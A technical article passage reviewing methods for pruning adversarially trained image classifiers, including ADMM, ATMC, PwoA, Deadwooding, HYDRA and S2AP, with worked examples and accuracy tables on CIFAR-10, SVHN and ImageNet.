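At size 4, with about a sixteenth of the weights, the ADMM network had lost only 2.1 points of robust accuracy and 3.9 points of clean accuracy. Both fell quickly at smaller sizes. ADMM beat the simpler procedure at every size, but by only 0.7 to 1.8 points of robust accuracy. Its largest advantage was 3.9 points of clean accuracy, at size 1.

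ADMM's advantage disappeared when the starting network was smaller and less of it was pruned. Pruning from size 4 to size 2 gave 43.14% robust accuracy with ADMM and 43.09% with the simpler procedure. From size 2 to size 1, the simpler procedure was slightly better, at 38.05% against 37.90%.

Starting from a larger network did not consistently make the pruned network more robust. ADMM reached between 37.8% and 38.0% robust accuracy at size 1 whether it started from size 2, 4, 8 or 16. On MNIST, the best size-1 network came from size 8, with 92.2% robust accuracy (40-step PGD, budget 0.3), while starting from size 16 gave 87.8%. Ye's team attributed the value of pruning to the surplus weights available during training, and these results suggest that a modest surplus is enough.

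They also tested whether the small network needed the trained weights or only suitable initial weights. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large network contains a small one whose initial weights happen to let it train well alone. On MNIST, they gave small networks initial weights from larger ones and trained them adversarially. Six of the ten combinations got stuck at 11.35% accuracy. One of the six was the step from size 4 to size 2, for which ADMM produced a network with 97.7% clean and 91.8% robust accuracy. The small network's gain from pruning therefore came mostly from the trained weights.

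### Changing the constraint, the loss or the multipliers

The constraint set S can describe other kinds of compression besides pruning. *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (Gui, Wang et al., 2019) introduced ATMC, which combines pruning with factorization and quantization. ATMC writes each layer's weight matrix as W = UV + C and limits the total number of nonzero entries in U, V and C across the network. The product UV can fill a large matrix using few stored numbers. If U has one nonzero column of 100 entries and V has one nonzero row of 100, then 200 numbers produce a matrix with 10,000 nonzero entries. C corrects individual entries of this product.

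Quantization limits how many different values the nonzero entries may take. With 8 bits, each matrix may use at most 256 values, so the network can store a short code for each entry instead of a 32-bit number. ATMC learns these values during training.

Projecting onto the sparsity and quantization limits at once is complicated, but projecting onto either one is simple. ATMC therefore applies one limit to each copy. It projects θ onto the sparsity limit after every gradient step, and it quantizes z by grouping the entries of θ + u into clusters, with one cluster fixed at zero. Ye's method instead uses the copy variable for pruning.

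Gui and colleagues compared ATMC with magnitude pruning followed by adversarial fine-tuning, and with plain projected gradient descent on the robust loss. These are the robust accuracies for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 under 7-step PGD at 8/255:

| Weights kept | Magnitude pruning | Projected gradient descent | ATMC, 32 bits | ATMC, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45.7% | 48.1% | 48.8% | 48.1% |
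| 0.3% | 42.5% | 45.6% | 46.5% | 44.9% |
| 0.1% | 34.0% | 35.3% | 36.1% | 35.3% |

The 8-bit networks need the least storage, about a quarter of the space of the others. Most of the gain over magnitude pruning already appears with projected gradient descent, which uses no second copy and no multipliers, so in these experiments training and pruning together mattered more than ADMM itself. The small further gain at 32 bits must come from the factorization, because the quantization limit has no practical effect at that precision.

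Ye's team reported the opposite for a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. A method closely related to projected gradient descent failed at high sparsity, while ADMM succeeded in the same training time. They gave no figures, so the disagreement is hard to resolve.

Another variant leaves ADMM alone and changes the loss. Running PGD for every batch is the most expensive part of Ye's method, and Jian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples*, removed it. Their method, PwoA, starts from a network that someone else has already trained adversarially. It uses this network as a fixed teacher and prunes a copy of it, the student. The loss measures how far the student's predicted probabilities are from the teacher's on clean images:

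$$\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h^{\tau}_{\theta}(x),\ T^{\tau}(x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The temperature τ, which PwoA sets to 30, flattens both sets so that the small probabilities of the wrong classes also affect the divergence. A second term makes each layer's output depend less on the details of the image and more on its label.

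PwoA also increases ρ, starting at 0.01 and multiplying it by 1.35 each round until it reaches 1. In the four-weight example, a small ρ let the loss change the mask and a large ρ made the mask settle, so increasing ρ gradually is a sensible way to get both effects.

The method works surprisingly well given that it never attacks the network. On CIFAR-10, the teacher was a wide residual network with 88.2% clean accuracy and 54.9% robust accuracy (20-step PGD, 8/255). The student had 88.5% clean accuracy with either a quarter or a sixteenth of the weights, and its robust accuracy was 51.5% and 47.2%, respectively. Jian and colleagues report that Ye's method and HYDRA needed four to seven times as much training time for the same robustness. This saving depends on already having a suitable robust teacher.

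Including the true labels in the loss harmed robustness. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, adding the ordinary classification loss at full weight raised clean accuracy from 60.9% to 78.7% but reduced robust accuracy from 32.6% to 2.8%. These results use the same attack and architecture, with a quarter of the weights. Training on clean labels rewards any pattern that predicts the class, including patterns an attacker can easily change.

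*Deadwooding* (Kaur, Fioretto and Salekin, 2022) is a Lagrangian dual method that keeps ADMM's multipliers but drops the second copy of the weights and the projection. It gives each weight a mask value between 0 and 1 and adds two penalties to the clean loss, one for lack of robustness and one for exceeding the size limit. Each penalty has its own multiplier, which the method increases after every round in proportion to how far the network still is from meeting that condition. Once enough mask values have fallen below a threshold, the method deletes the corresponding weights.

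(Kaur's team write the size limit as a condition that the Euclidean norm of the mask equals k. For a mask of k ones that norm is √k, so they presumably mean its square.)

The robustness penalty in Deadwooding doesn't involve an attack. For predicted probabilities p it is

$$1-\sum_{j}p_j^2$$

which is 0.9 when the network is completely undecided between ten classes and about 0.02 when it is 99% confident in one. The reasoning is that a confident prediction lies far from the boundary between classes, so an attacker has to change the image more. But confidence is a poor guide to robustness. GoogLeNet was 99.3% confident that the altered panda was a gibbon, which would earn a penalty of only 0.014. Deadwooding therefore belongs only loosely among methods that let the loss under attack choose the weights. Actual attacks enter during fine-tuning, which combines distillation with adversarial training.

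Fine-tuning seems to account for most of the pruned network's robustness. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at 95% sparsity, the full procedure gave 59.8% robust accuracy under PGD (presumably at 8/255, the budget used for the HYDRA figures in the same comparison). Robust accuracy was 13.0% when Kaur and colleagues fine-tuned with distillation on clean images only. The dense model reached 51.9%, well below the full procedure's 59.8%, so fine-tuning must have added robustness that the dense model lacked.

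### Is this still magnitude pruning?

Ye's method ranks weights by size in every projection and in the final cut, so it could be criticized as only a slower form of magnitude pruning. The usual reply is that the robust loss has already reshaped the weights by then, so their size indirectly reflects their importance. Piras and colleagues accept the distinction in their survey and put Ye's method, PwoA and Deadwooding together in a separate category from plain magnitude pruning.

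The reply is convincing about the final cut, because ADMM leaves such a wide gap between small and large weights that almost any rule would delete the same ones. Zhang and colleagues found a clear gap in histograms of LeNet-5 after ADMM between weights close to zero and the rest. In Deadwooding, the surviving weights were on average 1,100 times larger than the deleted ones at 90% sparsity and 2,381 times larger at 99%. Deleting the small weights lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

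But a wide gap doesn't show that the right weights are above it, because the pull will open a gap around whatever mask the projection chooses. With ρ = 20 in the four-weight example, the gap opens around the original magnitude mask, which the loss hasn't changed. How often the loss changes the initial mask in a full-size network matters more, and the evidence on this is indirect.

Ye's comparison gives the reply some support, since ADMM beat one-step pruning by up to 1.8 points of robust accuracy after heavy pruning. In Gui's experiments, projected gradient descent beat magnitude pruning by 1.3 to 3.1 points. These gains could come from better masks, but both methods also let the surviving weights adjust while the others shrink, which alone might explain a point or two.

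PwoA's evidence looks much stronger, but it doesn't separate the effect of the ADMM mask from that of fine-tuning. Jian and colleagues ran the same ADMM procedure with the ordinary classification loss on clean images in place of distillation. With a quarter of the weights left, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.7%, compared with 51.0% for distillation alone (20-step PGD, 8/255), and it collapsed under AutoAttack too. The magnitude cut was identical in both runs, so the difference came from the loss. However, each run also used its loss for 100 epochs of fine-tuning after the cut, and fine-tuning on clean images can destroy robustness whatever the mask. Separating the two effects would require giving the ADMM mask and the magnitude mask the same starting weights and the same fine-tuning.

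Evidence also suggests that ranking weights by size alone gives worse results, even within ADMM. Lee and colleagues replaced the standard projection with one that ranks weights by their size multiplied by a measure of their effect on the loss. For language models, this measure is the typical size of the weight's input. At 60% sparsity, the change lowered perplexity on WikiText from 9.20 to 8.30 for LLaMA-2 7B and from 15.90 to 12.18 for LLaMA-3 8B (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). This suggests that the loss provides information about a weight's importance that its size doesn't capture.

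The measure could also be the square root of the curvature, which is equivalent to the old rule of ranking weights by curvature times squared size. In the first round of the four-weight example, the 0.4 weight then scores 1.2 and the −0.5 weight scores 0.5, so the projection keeps the right weights from the start. Lee's experiments didn't involve adversarial training, and the curvature of a robust loss is harder to estimate because every estimate requires running an attack.

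## Learning the mask from the robust loss

ADMM uses the robust loss to reshape the weights and then ranks them by size, so a weight's value also determines its rank. HYDRA, the method of Sehwag and colleagues, keeps every weight at its trained value and gives it a separate importance score, which only determines whether the weight stays. Gradient descent on the robust loss adjusts the scores. In their survey, Piras and colleagues found that importance scores are the most common pruning criterion in the field, although some methods compute the scores from a formula instead of training them.

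The scores come from *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019), which looked for good sub-networks inside networks with random, untrained weights. An earlier method gave each weight a probability and drew a new random mask on every pass. Ramanujan's team suspected that this made the gradients too noisy, because the method would probably never sample the same sub-network twice. Their algorithm, edge-popup, always keeps the weights with the highest scores. In a random Wide ResNet-50, it found a sub-network that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet. HYDRA applies edge-popup to a trained robust network, replaces the clean loss with the robust loss, and chooses the starting scores differently.

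### The procedure

HYDRA starts from an adversarially trained network, freezes its weights and attaches a score to each one. It then repeats three steps for every batch of images:

1. In each layer, keep the k weights with the largest absolute scores and set the others to zero.
2. Attack the masked network with PGD.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images and update all the scores by gradient descent, including those of the removed weights.

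Here k is the number of weights the layer may keep. On CIFAR-10 the search runs for 20 epochs. The method then fixes the mask, discards the scores and fine-tunes the remaining weights with adversarial training, starting from their trained values.

Unlike ADMM, the search attacks the masked network from the first round. An epoch of search takes about as much compute as an epoch of adversarial training, since both need the same attack and gradients. The loss in the third step can be any robust training loss, including one with a provable guarantee.

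### The gradient of a score

Let θᵢ be a trained weight, sᵢ its score and mᵢ its mask entry. The masked network uses the effective weight θ̂ᵢ = θᵢmᵢ. The mask entry is h(|sᵢ|), where h is 1 if the absolute score is among the top k in the layer and 0 otherwise. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\hat\theta_i}\cdot\frac{\partial\hat\theta_i}{\partial m_i}\cdot\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial |s_i|}\cdot\frac{\partial |s_i|}{\partial s_i}$$

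The first factor is the gradient of the loss with respect to the effective weight, which backpropagation computes on the attacked images. The second is θᵢ, and the fourth is the sign of sᵢ. The third is zero almost everywhere, so the product is too.

The straight-through estimator replaces this third factor with 1, as if h were the identity function. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The forward pass still uses real zeros and ones, and only the backward pass pretends otherwise. What remains is

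$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}\approx\frac{\partial L}{\partial\hat\theta_i}\cdot\theta_i\cdot\mathrm{sgn}(s_i)$$

The sign appears because HYDRA ranks weights by absolute score. (Edge-popup keeps all its scores positive and so has no need of it.) It cancels when we look at the rank. A gradient step of size α changes the absolute score to

$$|s_i|-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\hat\theta_i}\,\theta_i$$

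unless the step carries the score past zero. A weight therefore moves up the ranking when its value and its gradient have opposite signs. That is exactly when ordinary training would push the weight further from zero, so the score adds up how strongly the robust loss favours a larger version of the weight.

A removed weight has an effective value of zero, but it can return because its gradient is usually not zero. The gradient is usually nonzero because moving the effective weight away from zero would change the output of its unit.

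The linear classifier with weights 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 illustrates this. The average evidence for its three inputs was 0.35, 0.90 and 0.60, and the attack budget was 0.3. Magnitude pruning deleted the 0.5 weight when it should have deleted the 1.0 weight. Suppose the loss is minus the robust margin, the scores start out equal to the weights, and the step size is 0.1.

For a kept weight, the gradient is the budget minus the evidence, which gives −0.05 for the 1.0 weight and −0.60 for the 0.8 weight. The removed weight's gradient is minus its full evidence, also −0.60, because the attacker gains nothing by changing an input that the masked classifier ignores. Multiplying each gradient's magnitude by the weight and the step size gives score increases of 0.005, 0.048 and 0.030 per step.

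| Step | Score of the 1.0 weight | Score of the 0.8 weight | Score of the 0.5 weight | Weights kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 1.0 and 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.050 | 1.280 | 0.800 | 1.0 and 0.8 |
| 21 | 1.105 | 1.808 | 1.130 | 0.8 and 0.5 |

At step 21 the 0.5 weight overtakes and replaces the 1.0 weight, and the robust margin rises from 0.53 to 0.63, although none of the weights has changed in value.

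### Why the starting scores matter

Edge-popup starts from random scores. HYDRA starts from scores proportional to the trained weights, a choice that Sehwag and colleagues call scaled initialization:

$$s_i=c\,\frac{\theta_i}{\max_j|\theta_j|}$$

The maximum is over the weights in the same layer, so the largest absolute score in each layer is c. *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, which reuses this rule for HARP, sets c to the square root of 6/n, where n is the number of weights in each filter. For a filter of 4,608 weights, c is about 0.036. A common random initialization for ReLU networks draws weights from the same range, −c to c, so scaled initialization mainly adds the order of the scores.

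The initial order of the scores has a large effect. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at 99% sparsity, HYDRA reached 41.7% robust accuracy (PGD with 50 steps, 8/255) when it started from scaled scores and about 36.5% when it started from random ones. Magnitude pruning, which amounts to using the scaled scores without any search, reached 34.1%. Searching from random scores improved on that by only about a third as much as searching from scaled scores did.

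NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Sehwag and colleagues asked why this happens, and one complained that the paper offered no explanation, even an intuitive one. In the same group's 2019 experiments, a magnitude-pruned VGG-16 was already at chance level at 90% sparsity before fine-tuning, and it is unlikely to have done any better at 99%. The magnitude mask therefore probably doesn't help by giving the search a working network to improve.

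The gradient formula suggests a more convincing reason. A score changes in proportion to the size of its weight, so with equal gradients, the score of a 0.1 weight moves a hundred times as fast as that of a 0.001 weight. Most weights in a trained network are small, so randomly initialized scores fill most of the mask with small weights. Their scores barely move, so these weights can stay in the mask for many epochs while contributing almost nothing. Under scaled initialization, the same weights start at the bottom of the ranking, where slow-moving scores do little harm. If this is right, HYDRA also retains some of magnitude pruning's bias toward large weights.

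*Ex uno plures* (2021), a paper from another group that uses edge-popup to split one trained network into several sub-networks, also replaces the random starting scores with trained weights divided by the largest weight in the layer.

### Data, training time and ImageNet

The search needs a fair amount of data. Sehwag and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-10 images it used and found that a small number helped very little. The improvement became clear at around 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set, and grew further with more. The search adjusts millions of scores, so it could easily overfit the mask to a few hundred images.

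Training time mattered less. They tried between 1 and 100 epochs of search, and the first few gave a large part of the gain, with diminishing improvements after that. Their choice of 20 epochs seems a reasonable compromise for CIFAR-10.

HYDRA's advantage in robust accuracy over magnitude pruning on CIFAR-10 grows with sparsity and is 3.5 points at 95% sparsity (VGG-16, PGD with 50 steps, 8/255).

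The same tendency appears on ImageNet, where robustness is much lower. Sehwag and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and extended the search to 90 epochs. The dense model had 32.0% robust accuracy (PGD, 4/255). At 95% sparsity HYDRA kept 21.4%, compared with 19.6% for magnitude pruning, and at 99% it kept 13.0%, compared with 9.8%. Even with HYDRA, the network lost about 59% of its robust accuracy at 99% sparsity.

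### Comparison with ADMM

One NeurIPS reviewer considered magnitude pruning a weak baseline and argued that the main comparison should be with ADMM, which also uses robust training in the pruning step. Sehwag and colleagues compared HYDRA with ADMM on VGG-16 and CIFAR-10, starting both from the same pretrained network. At 90% sparsity, HYDRA had 45.1% robust accuracy and ADMM had 44.4%; at 99%, the figures were 37.9% and 34.1% (PGD, 8/255). The pretrained network was evidently less robust than the one in their main experiments, where HYDRA reached 41.7% at 99% sparsity.

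HYDRA also needed only 20 epochs of pruning, compared with 100 for ADMM. On MobileNet-v2, a compact network designed for phones, HYDRA converged but ADMM did not. ADMM might have converged with a different penalty strength, but HYDRA has the practical advantage of not needing one to be tuned.

HYDRA's robust accuracy was lower in later tests with AutoAttack. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2023), in *Samples on Thin Ice*, measured 46.7% at 90% sparsity and 45.1% at 95% on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The original VGG-16 results under PGD were 49.5% and 48.7%.

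The benchmark in the survey by Piras and colleagues gives a more mixed picture of the comparison with ADMM. They trained HYDRA without the extra images that Sehwag's team had used. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Network | Method | Dense model | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | ADMM | 41.6% | 39.9% | 38.4% | 31.3% |
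| VGG-16 | HYDRA | 42.8% | 43.8% | 42.6% | 35.6% |
| ResNet-18 | ADMM | 44.4% | 43.7% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| ResNet-18 | HYDRA | 46.9% | 43.3% | 42.5% | 38.8% |

On VGG-16, HYDRA leads by about four points at every sparsity, much more than the difference between the dense models. On ResNet-18, the two methods are level at 90% and 95% sparsity, even though HYDRA started from a network 2.5 points more robust. ADMM lost less than a point at 90% sparsity, while HYDRA lost 3.6. At 99%, HYDRA leads by only 1.6 points, also less than its initial advantage. I would not read much into any single number, but Sehwag's result on VGG-16 doesn't generalize to every architecture.

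### A mask as a form of training

Sehwag and colleagues also searched for a mask in a wide residual network trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images, which had almost no robustness to preserve. The sub-network they found kept half of the weights and had 43.5% robust accuracy (PGD, 8/255). This was well below the 55.2% that the same architecture had when HYDRA pruned it to 90% sparsity from adversarially trained weights, but all of the sub-network's robustness came from the choice of which weights to set to zero. Learning a mask is therefore a restricted kind of training, in which each weight can be either zero or the value it already has. Ramanujan and colleagues had shown this for clean accuracy with random networks. *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (2021) reports robust sub-networks in random networks too, although Piras and colleagues could not reproduce the method's published results in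 their benchmark. Because learning a mask is itself training, HYDRA's advantage over magnitude pruning may come partly from discovering which weights already supported the network's robustness, and partly from 20 additional epochs of adversarial training applied to the mask.

Another reviewer raised a related problem: the experiments don't clearly separate the effect of the pruning algorithm from that of the loss it uses. Magnitude pruning has neither learned scores nor a robust loss, so HYDRA's 7.6-point lead over it at 99% sparsity could be due to either. Running the same search with the clean loss, followed by the same adversarial fine-tuning, would show how much the attacks contribute to the choice of weights.

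### Weak points of the search

The score gradient is biased. The 2013 paper on the straight-through estimator reports this bias and adds that the estimate has the right sign for a single layer of units but not necessarily through several. The sign problem is less serious for HYDRA, because the gradient of each score passes through only one straight-through step, however deep the network is. The error comes mostly from extrapolating the effect of a very small change in an effective weight to a swap, which sets one weight to zero and restores another to its full value. The gradient also treats each weight separately. If two removed weights carry the same signal, both have a strong gradient and both may return, although one would have been enough.

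Ramanujan and colleagues partly justify these score updates by proving that when one weight replaces another at the input of the same unit, and nothing else in the mask changes, the loss on the current batch falls. The new weight replaces the old one only if its score rose by more in that step, and the score changes are proportional to the predicted reductions in the loss. The proof ignores second-order terms, so it requires a smooth loss and a small change in the unit's input. It also assumes a single swap, whereas in practice many weights swap at once.

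Adversarial training also breaks the assumption that the images stay the same. At step 21 of the three-weight example, the 1.0 weight has just left the mask. The attack now leaves its input unchanged and alters the 0.5 weight's input instead, so the 1.0 weight's score rises by 0.035 per step and the 0.5 weight's by only 0.015. At step 23 the 1.0 weight returns and the robust margin drops back to 0.53. The two weights then keep replacing each other. Every swap lowers the loss on the images as they were last attacked, but when the worse mask returns, the next attack more than cancels the gain.

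A deep network should suffer less from this, because removing one weight still leaves a pixel many other paths to the output, and the attacker still has a reason to change that pixel. Even so, Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn in *S2AP* that small changes in the scores can alter much of the mask, and they propose a smoother search.

Another limitation is that the weights are frozen, so a weight can look indispensable only because its neighbours can't adjust to take over its role. *Movement Pruning* (2020), a method for language models, uses the same straight-through scores but trains the weights at the same time, so the choice of mask can take some of this adjustment into account. An advantage of freezing is that a removed weight always returns with its full trained value. ADMM lets the weights adapt during pruning and still did worse than HYDRA on VGG-16, so freezing is probably not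 a serious limitation.

Keeping the same percentage of weights in every layer is harder to justify. Ramanujan's team did this for simplicity, and HYDRA does the same. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters, each with a 3-by-3 grid of weights for each of three colour channels, or 1,728 weights in total. At 99% sparsity it keeps 17, so at least 47 of the 64 filters have no weights left and pass on nothing about the image. A later layer with 2.36 million weights keeps about 23,600. Swapping one of 17 weights can change the output of the whole network, while swapping one of 23,600 hardly matters, so the search is also least stable in the smallest layers. *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* argues that how many weights each layer keeps is as important as which ones.

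## Making the mask search stable

In HYDRA's search, two weights with nearly equal scores can keep replacing each other in the mask. Piras and colleagues designed S2AP (score-space sharpness-aware adversarial pruning) to make the search less sensitive to small changes in the scores. It can be added to any method that learns scores. They tested it mainly on HYDRA and on HARP, which also learns how many weights to keep in each layer.

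### Near-ties at the cut-off

Suppose a layer keeps two of its four weights, and their scores are 0.900, 0.501, 0.499 and 0.200. Raising the third score by 0.003 makes the layer keep the third weight instead of the second. Raising it by another 0.3 doesn't change which weights are kept. The robust loss therefore jumps only where two scores tie at the cut-off, and the size of the jump depends on the two weights being swapped. The swap is harmless if they carry the same signal, but if they carry different signals, it can remove one that the rest of the network depends on.

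Such swaps can be common in sparse training of language models. *Accelerating Transformer Pre-training with 2:4 Sparsity* (2024) studied masks that keep two of every four weights, and found that the mask changed most often in blocks where the best and second-best choices were nearly tied. *S-STE* (2024) describes the flip rate, the fraction of mask entries that change from one step to the next. This rate should start high, while training explores different masks, and then fall to zero, but with a hard cut-off and a straight-through estimator it can stay at 6% throughout training. These methods rank the weights themselves and involve no attacks, but their cut-off works like HYDRA's.

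### Measuring sharpness and stability

A loss is sharp at a point if a small move from there can raise the loss a lot. One measure of sharpness is λ, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Near a minimum, moving a distance r in the most curved direction raises the loss by about ½λr². Piras and colleagues estimated λ by multiplying a random vector by the Hessian ten times and rescaling it to length one each time, which turns the vector towards the most curved direction.

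The true Hessian is of no use here, because a loss that is constant between jumps has second derivatives of zero. Automatic differentiation gives other values only because the straight-through estimator treats the mask as the identity. Applying that rule twice gives, up to signs,

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial s_i\,\partial s_j}\approx\theta_i\,\theta_j\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\hat\theta_i\,\partial\hat\theta_j}$$

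The eigenvalue therefore measures how sharply the loss curves as the effective weights change, and large weights influence it more. It does not directly measure the effect of swapping two weights.

The second measure does include swaps. It is the largest rise in the robust loss L̂ that a bounded change ν in the scores can cause:

$$\max_{|\nu_i|\le\rho c_i}\ \hat L(\theta\odot M(s+\nu,k))-\hat L(\theta\odot M(s,k))$$

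Here M(s, k) is the mask for scores s. Multiplying every score in a layer by ten leaves the mask unchanged, so the factors cᵢ adapt the limit to the scale of the scores.

Piras and colleagues define mask stability by the normalized Hamming distance, the fraction of entries in which the mask at epoch t differs from the first mask:

$$h_t=\frac{\|m_0\oplus m_t\|_1}{p}$$

A lower h means a more stable mask. In the four-weight example, one swap changes two of the four entries, so h is 0.5. The maximum h is 0.4 at 80% sparsity and 0.02 at 99%, so values at different sparsities are not comparable.

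A low h can also mean that the search has barely moved, because S2AP measures stability as the distance to the initial mask. HYDRA and HARP start from roughly the magnitude mask, so a search that learned nothing would be perfectly stable by this definition. *Pruning Large Language Models with Semi-Structural Adaptive Sparse Training* (2024) uses two separate measures: the flip rate for stability from step to step, and the distance to the initial mask for how many weights have left or returned overall. Under its training schedule, the mask moved far from the initial one and still settled by the end.

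### How S2AP changes the search

S2AP looks for scores that still give a low robust loss after the worst small perturbation z:

$$\min_s\ \max_{\|z_l\|\le\gamma\|s_l\|}\ \hat L(\theta\odot M(s+z,k))$$

The limit applies separately to each layer l. For every batch of images, the method does the following:

1. Attack the masked network with PGD.
2. Take one gradient step on z towards a higher robust loss.
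3. In each layer, shrink z if it is longer than γ times the layer's vector of scores.
4. Add z to the scores and update them with the gradient at this perturbed point.
5. Subtract z again.
6. Save the scores if their robust loss is the lowest so far.

The first five of the 20 search epochs are an ordinary warm-up without z. The limit must be relative because scores differ in size between layers, so a fixed limit could have no effect in one layer and overwhelm another. The final mask comes from the saved scores.

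(The published pseudocode subtracts z in step 5 without having added it in step 4, which would shift the scores by an extra −z each time. The steps above follow the formula of the older method on which S2AP is based.)

The mask either keeps a weight or removes it, so z changes the gradient only when it swaps weights. Otherwise, S2AP makes an ordinary update. Piras and colleagues set γ between 0.001 and 0.0075, so z can swap only a few weights. In a layer of 2.36 million weights at 90% sparsity, with bell-shaped scores and γ at 0.001, a perturbation spread evenly over the layer could swap about 490 of the 236,000 kept weights. S2AP thus trains the scores on masks with a few borderline weights swapped, which should favour a mask that still works well after small changes.

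### The link to adversarial weight perturbation

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduced the older method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), for dense networks. AWP perturbs each layer's weights slightly to increase the robust loss, computes the gradient at the perturbed weights, updates the weights and then removes the perturbation.

It is meant to reduce robust overfitting. A ResNet-18 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs reached 84% robust accuracy on the training images but only 43% on the test images (10-step PGD, 8/255). Its test robustness had peaked around epoch 103, and afterwards the loss became sharper around the weights as the gap between training and test robustness widened.

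A flat loss alone does not make a network robust. Stopping training early gave the flattest loss of the methods compared, but not the best test robustness, because the network hadn't learned enough from the training images. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes AWP's gain mainly to less overfitting. It also found that large perturbations reduce robustness because the network uses capacity to resist them, and a pruned network has little spare capacity.

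S2AP uses AWP during fine-tuning, when the mask is fixed, and perturbs only the surviving weights. The original HARP and HYDRA networks in the comparison had ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, so the main results measure the combined effect of a different mask search and different fine-tuning.

### Results under AutoAttack

Piras and colleagues used the TRADES loss on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with 100 epochs of pretraining, 20 of mask search and 100 of fine-tuning. These are the robust accuracies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, with standard deviations. The dense model's robust accuracy was 49.36%.

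| Sparsity | HARP | HARP with S2AP | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48.86 ± 0.16 | 50.10 ± 0.21 | 47.55 ± 0.81 | 48.30 ± 0.91 |
| 90% | 49.47 ± 0.24 | 50.34 ± 0.33 | 46.76 ± 1.34 | 47.27 ± 1.09 |
| 95% | 48.29 ± 0.44 | 49.50 ± 0.46 | 42.95 ± 1.38 | 44.21 ± 0.92 |
| 99% | 42.24 ± 0.13 | 42.98 ± 0.39 | 36.10 ± 1.41 | 37.24 ± 1.20 |

Across ResNet-18, VGG-16 and a wide residual network, S2AP raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 23 of 24 comparisons, by at most 1.3 points. The exception was the wide network with HYDRA at 99% sparsity, where robust accuracy fell from 42.28% to 42.01%. The gains are larger than the original method's standard deviation with HARP, but every gain with HYDRA is smaller. Still, so many small gains in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance.

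Tuning γ gave S2AP some advantage. Piras and colleagues tried six values for each network and dataset at 90% sparsity and kept the one with the highest robust accuracy. Picking the best of several noisy results exaggerates the gain. The exaggeration should be greatest at 90% sparsity, where they chose γ, but the gains there are no larger than at other sparsities, so tuning probably explains only a small part of the improvement.

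The SVHN results are much less regular. S2AP lowered robust accuracy in four of 24 comparisons (AutoAttack, 8/255). With HYDRA, the wide network gained 11.2 points at 99% sparsity but lost 5.1 at 95%. The original HYDRA networks were just as erratic, with robust accuracy of 36.3% at 90% sparsity, 44.0% at 95% and 31.2% at 99%. The reported standard deviations are mostly around one point or less, so they evidently leave out some large source of variation. The biggest gains and losses on SVHN are therefore not good evidence about S2AP.

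On ImageNet, S2AP improved ResNet-50's robust accuracy under AutoAttack in all eight comparisons. With HARP, robust accuracy rose from 33.01% to 34.60% at 80% sparsity and from 12.92% to 15.75% at 99%. The largest gain was 4.1 points, with HYDRA at 90% sparsity. Clean accuracy also rose, by 5.5 points for HARP at 99% sparsity.

Piras and colleagues give 8/255 as the budget for every test, but they may have meant the usual 4/255 for ImageNet. Their dense ResNet-50 had 36.8% robust accuracy, higher than the 32.0% of Sehwag's dense ResNet-50 under plain PGD at 4/255.

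### A small vision transformer

Piras and colleagues also applied HYDRA to a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. As far as they know, this was the first adversarial pruning of such a network. Their transformer has eight layers and divides each CIFAR-10 image into 64 patches. They pruned all its linear layers except the last, which produces the classification.

| Sparsity | Robust accuracy: HYDRA | Robust accuracy: HYDRA with S2AP | Clean accuracy: HYDRA | Clean accuracy: HYDRA with S2AP |
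|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26.45% | 27.85% | 63.93% | 64.53% |
| 40% | 25.27% | 26.32% | 63.89% | 64.08% |
| 50% | 24.71% | 25.86% | 63.02% | 63.87% |

The robust figures are for AutoAttack at 8/255. S2AP adds between 1.0 and 1.4 points, but without a measure of spread it is hard to tell how reliable the gain is. The network is also far weaker than the convolutional ones, and it keeps half its weights even at the highest sparsity tested. The test shows that learned scores can work in a transformer, but not whether a transformer can stay robust at 90% sparsity or more.

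### How much the mask contributes

Piras and colleagues also tested the networks after pruning but before fine-tuning, to isolate the effect of the mask. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results, all under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network, method and sparsity | Before fine-tuning: original | Before fine-tuning: S2AP | After fine-tuning: original | After fine-tuning: S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
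| VGG-16, HARP, 99% | 24.22% | 36.41% | 41.38% | 42.04% |
| VGG-16, HYDRA, 95% | 31.81% | 38.03% | 40.75% | 41.48% |
| ResNet-18, HARP, 80% | 48.88% | 49.55% | 48.86% | 50.10% |
| ResNet-18, HARP, 95% | 49.04% | 48.43% | 48.29% | 49.50% |

For VGG-16 with HARP at 99% sparsity, S2AP's mask is 12 points better before fine-tuning but only 0.7 points better afterwards. The original mask had evidently kept weights that could become robust with more training. A better mask is therefore much more useful to someone who can't fine-tune the network.

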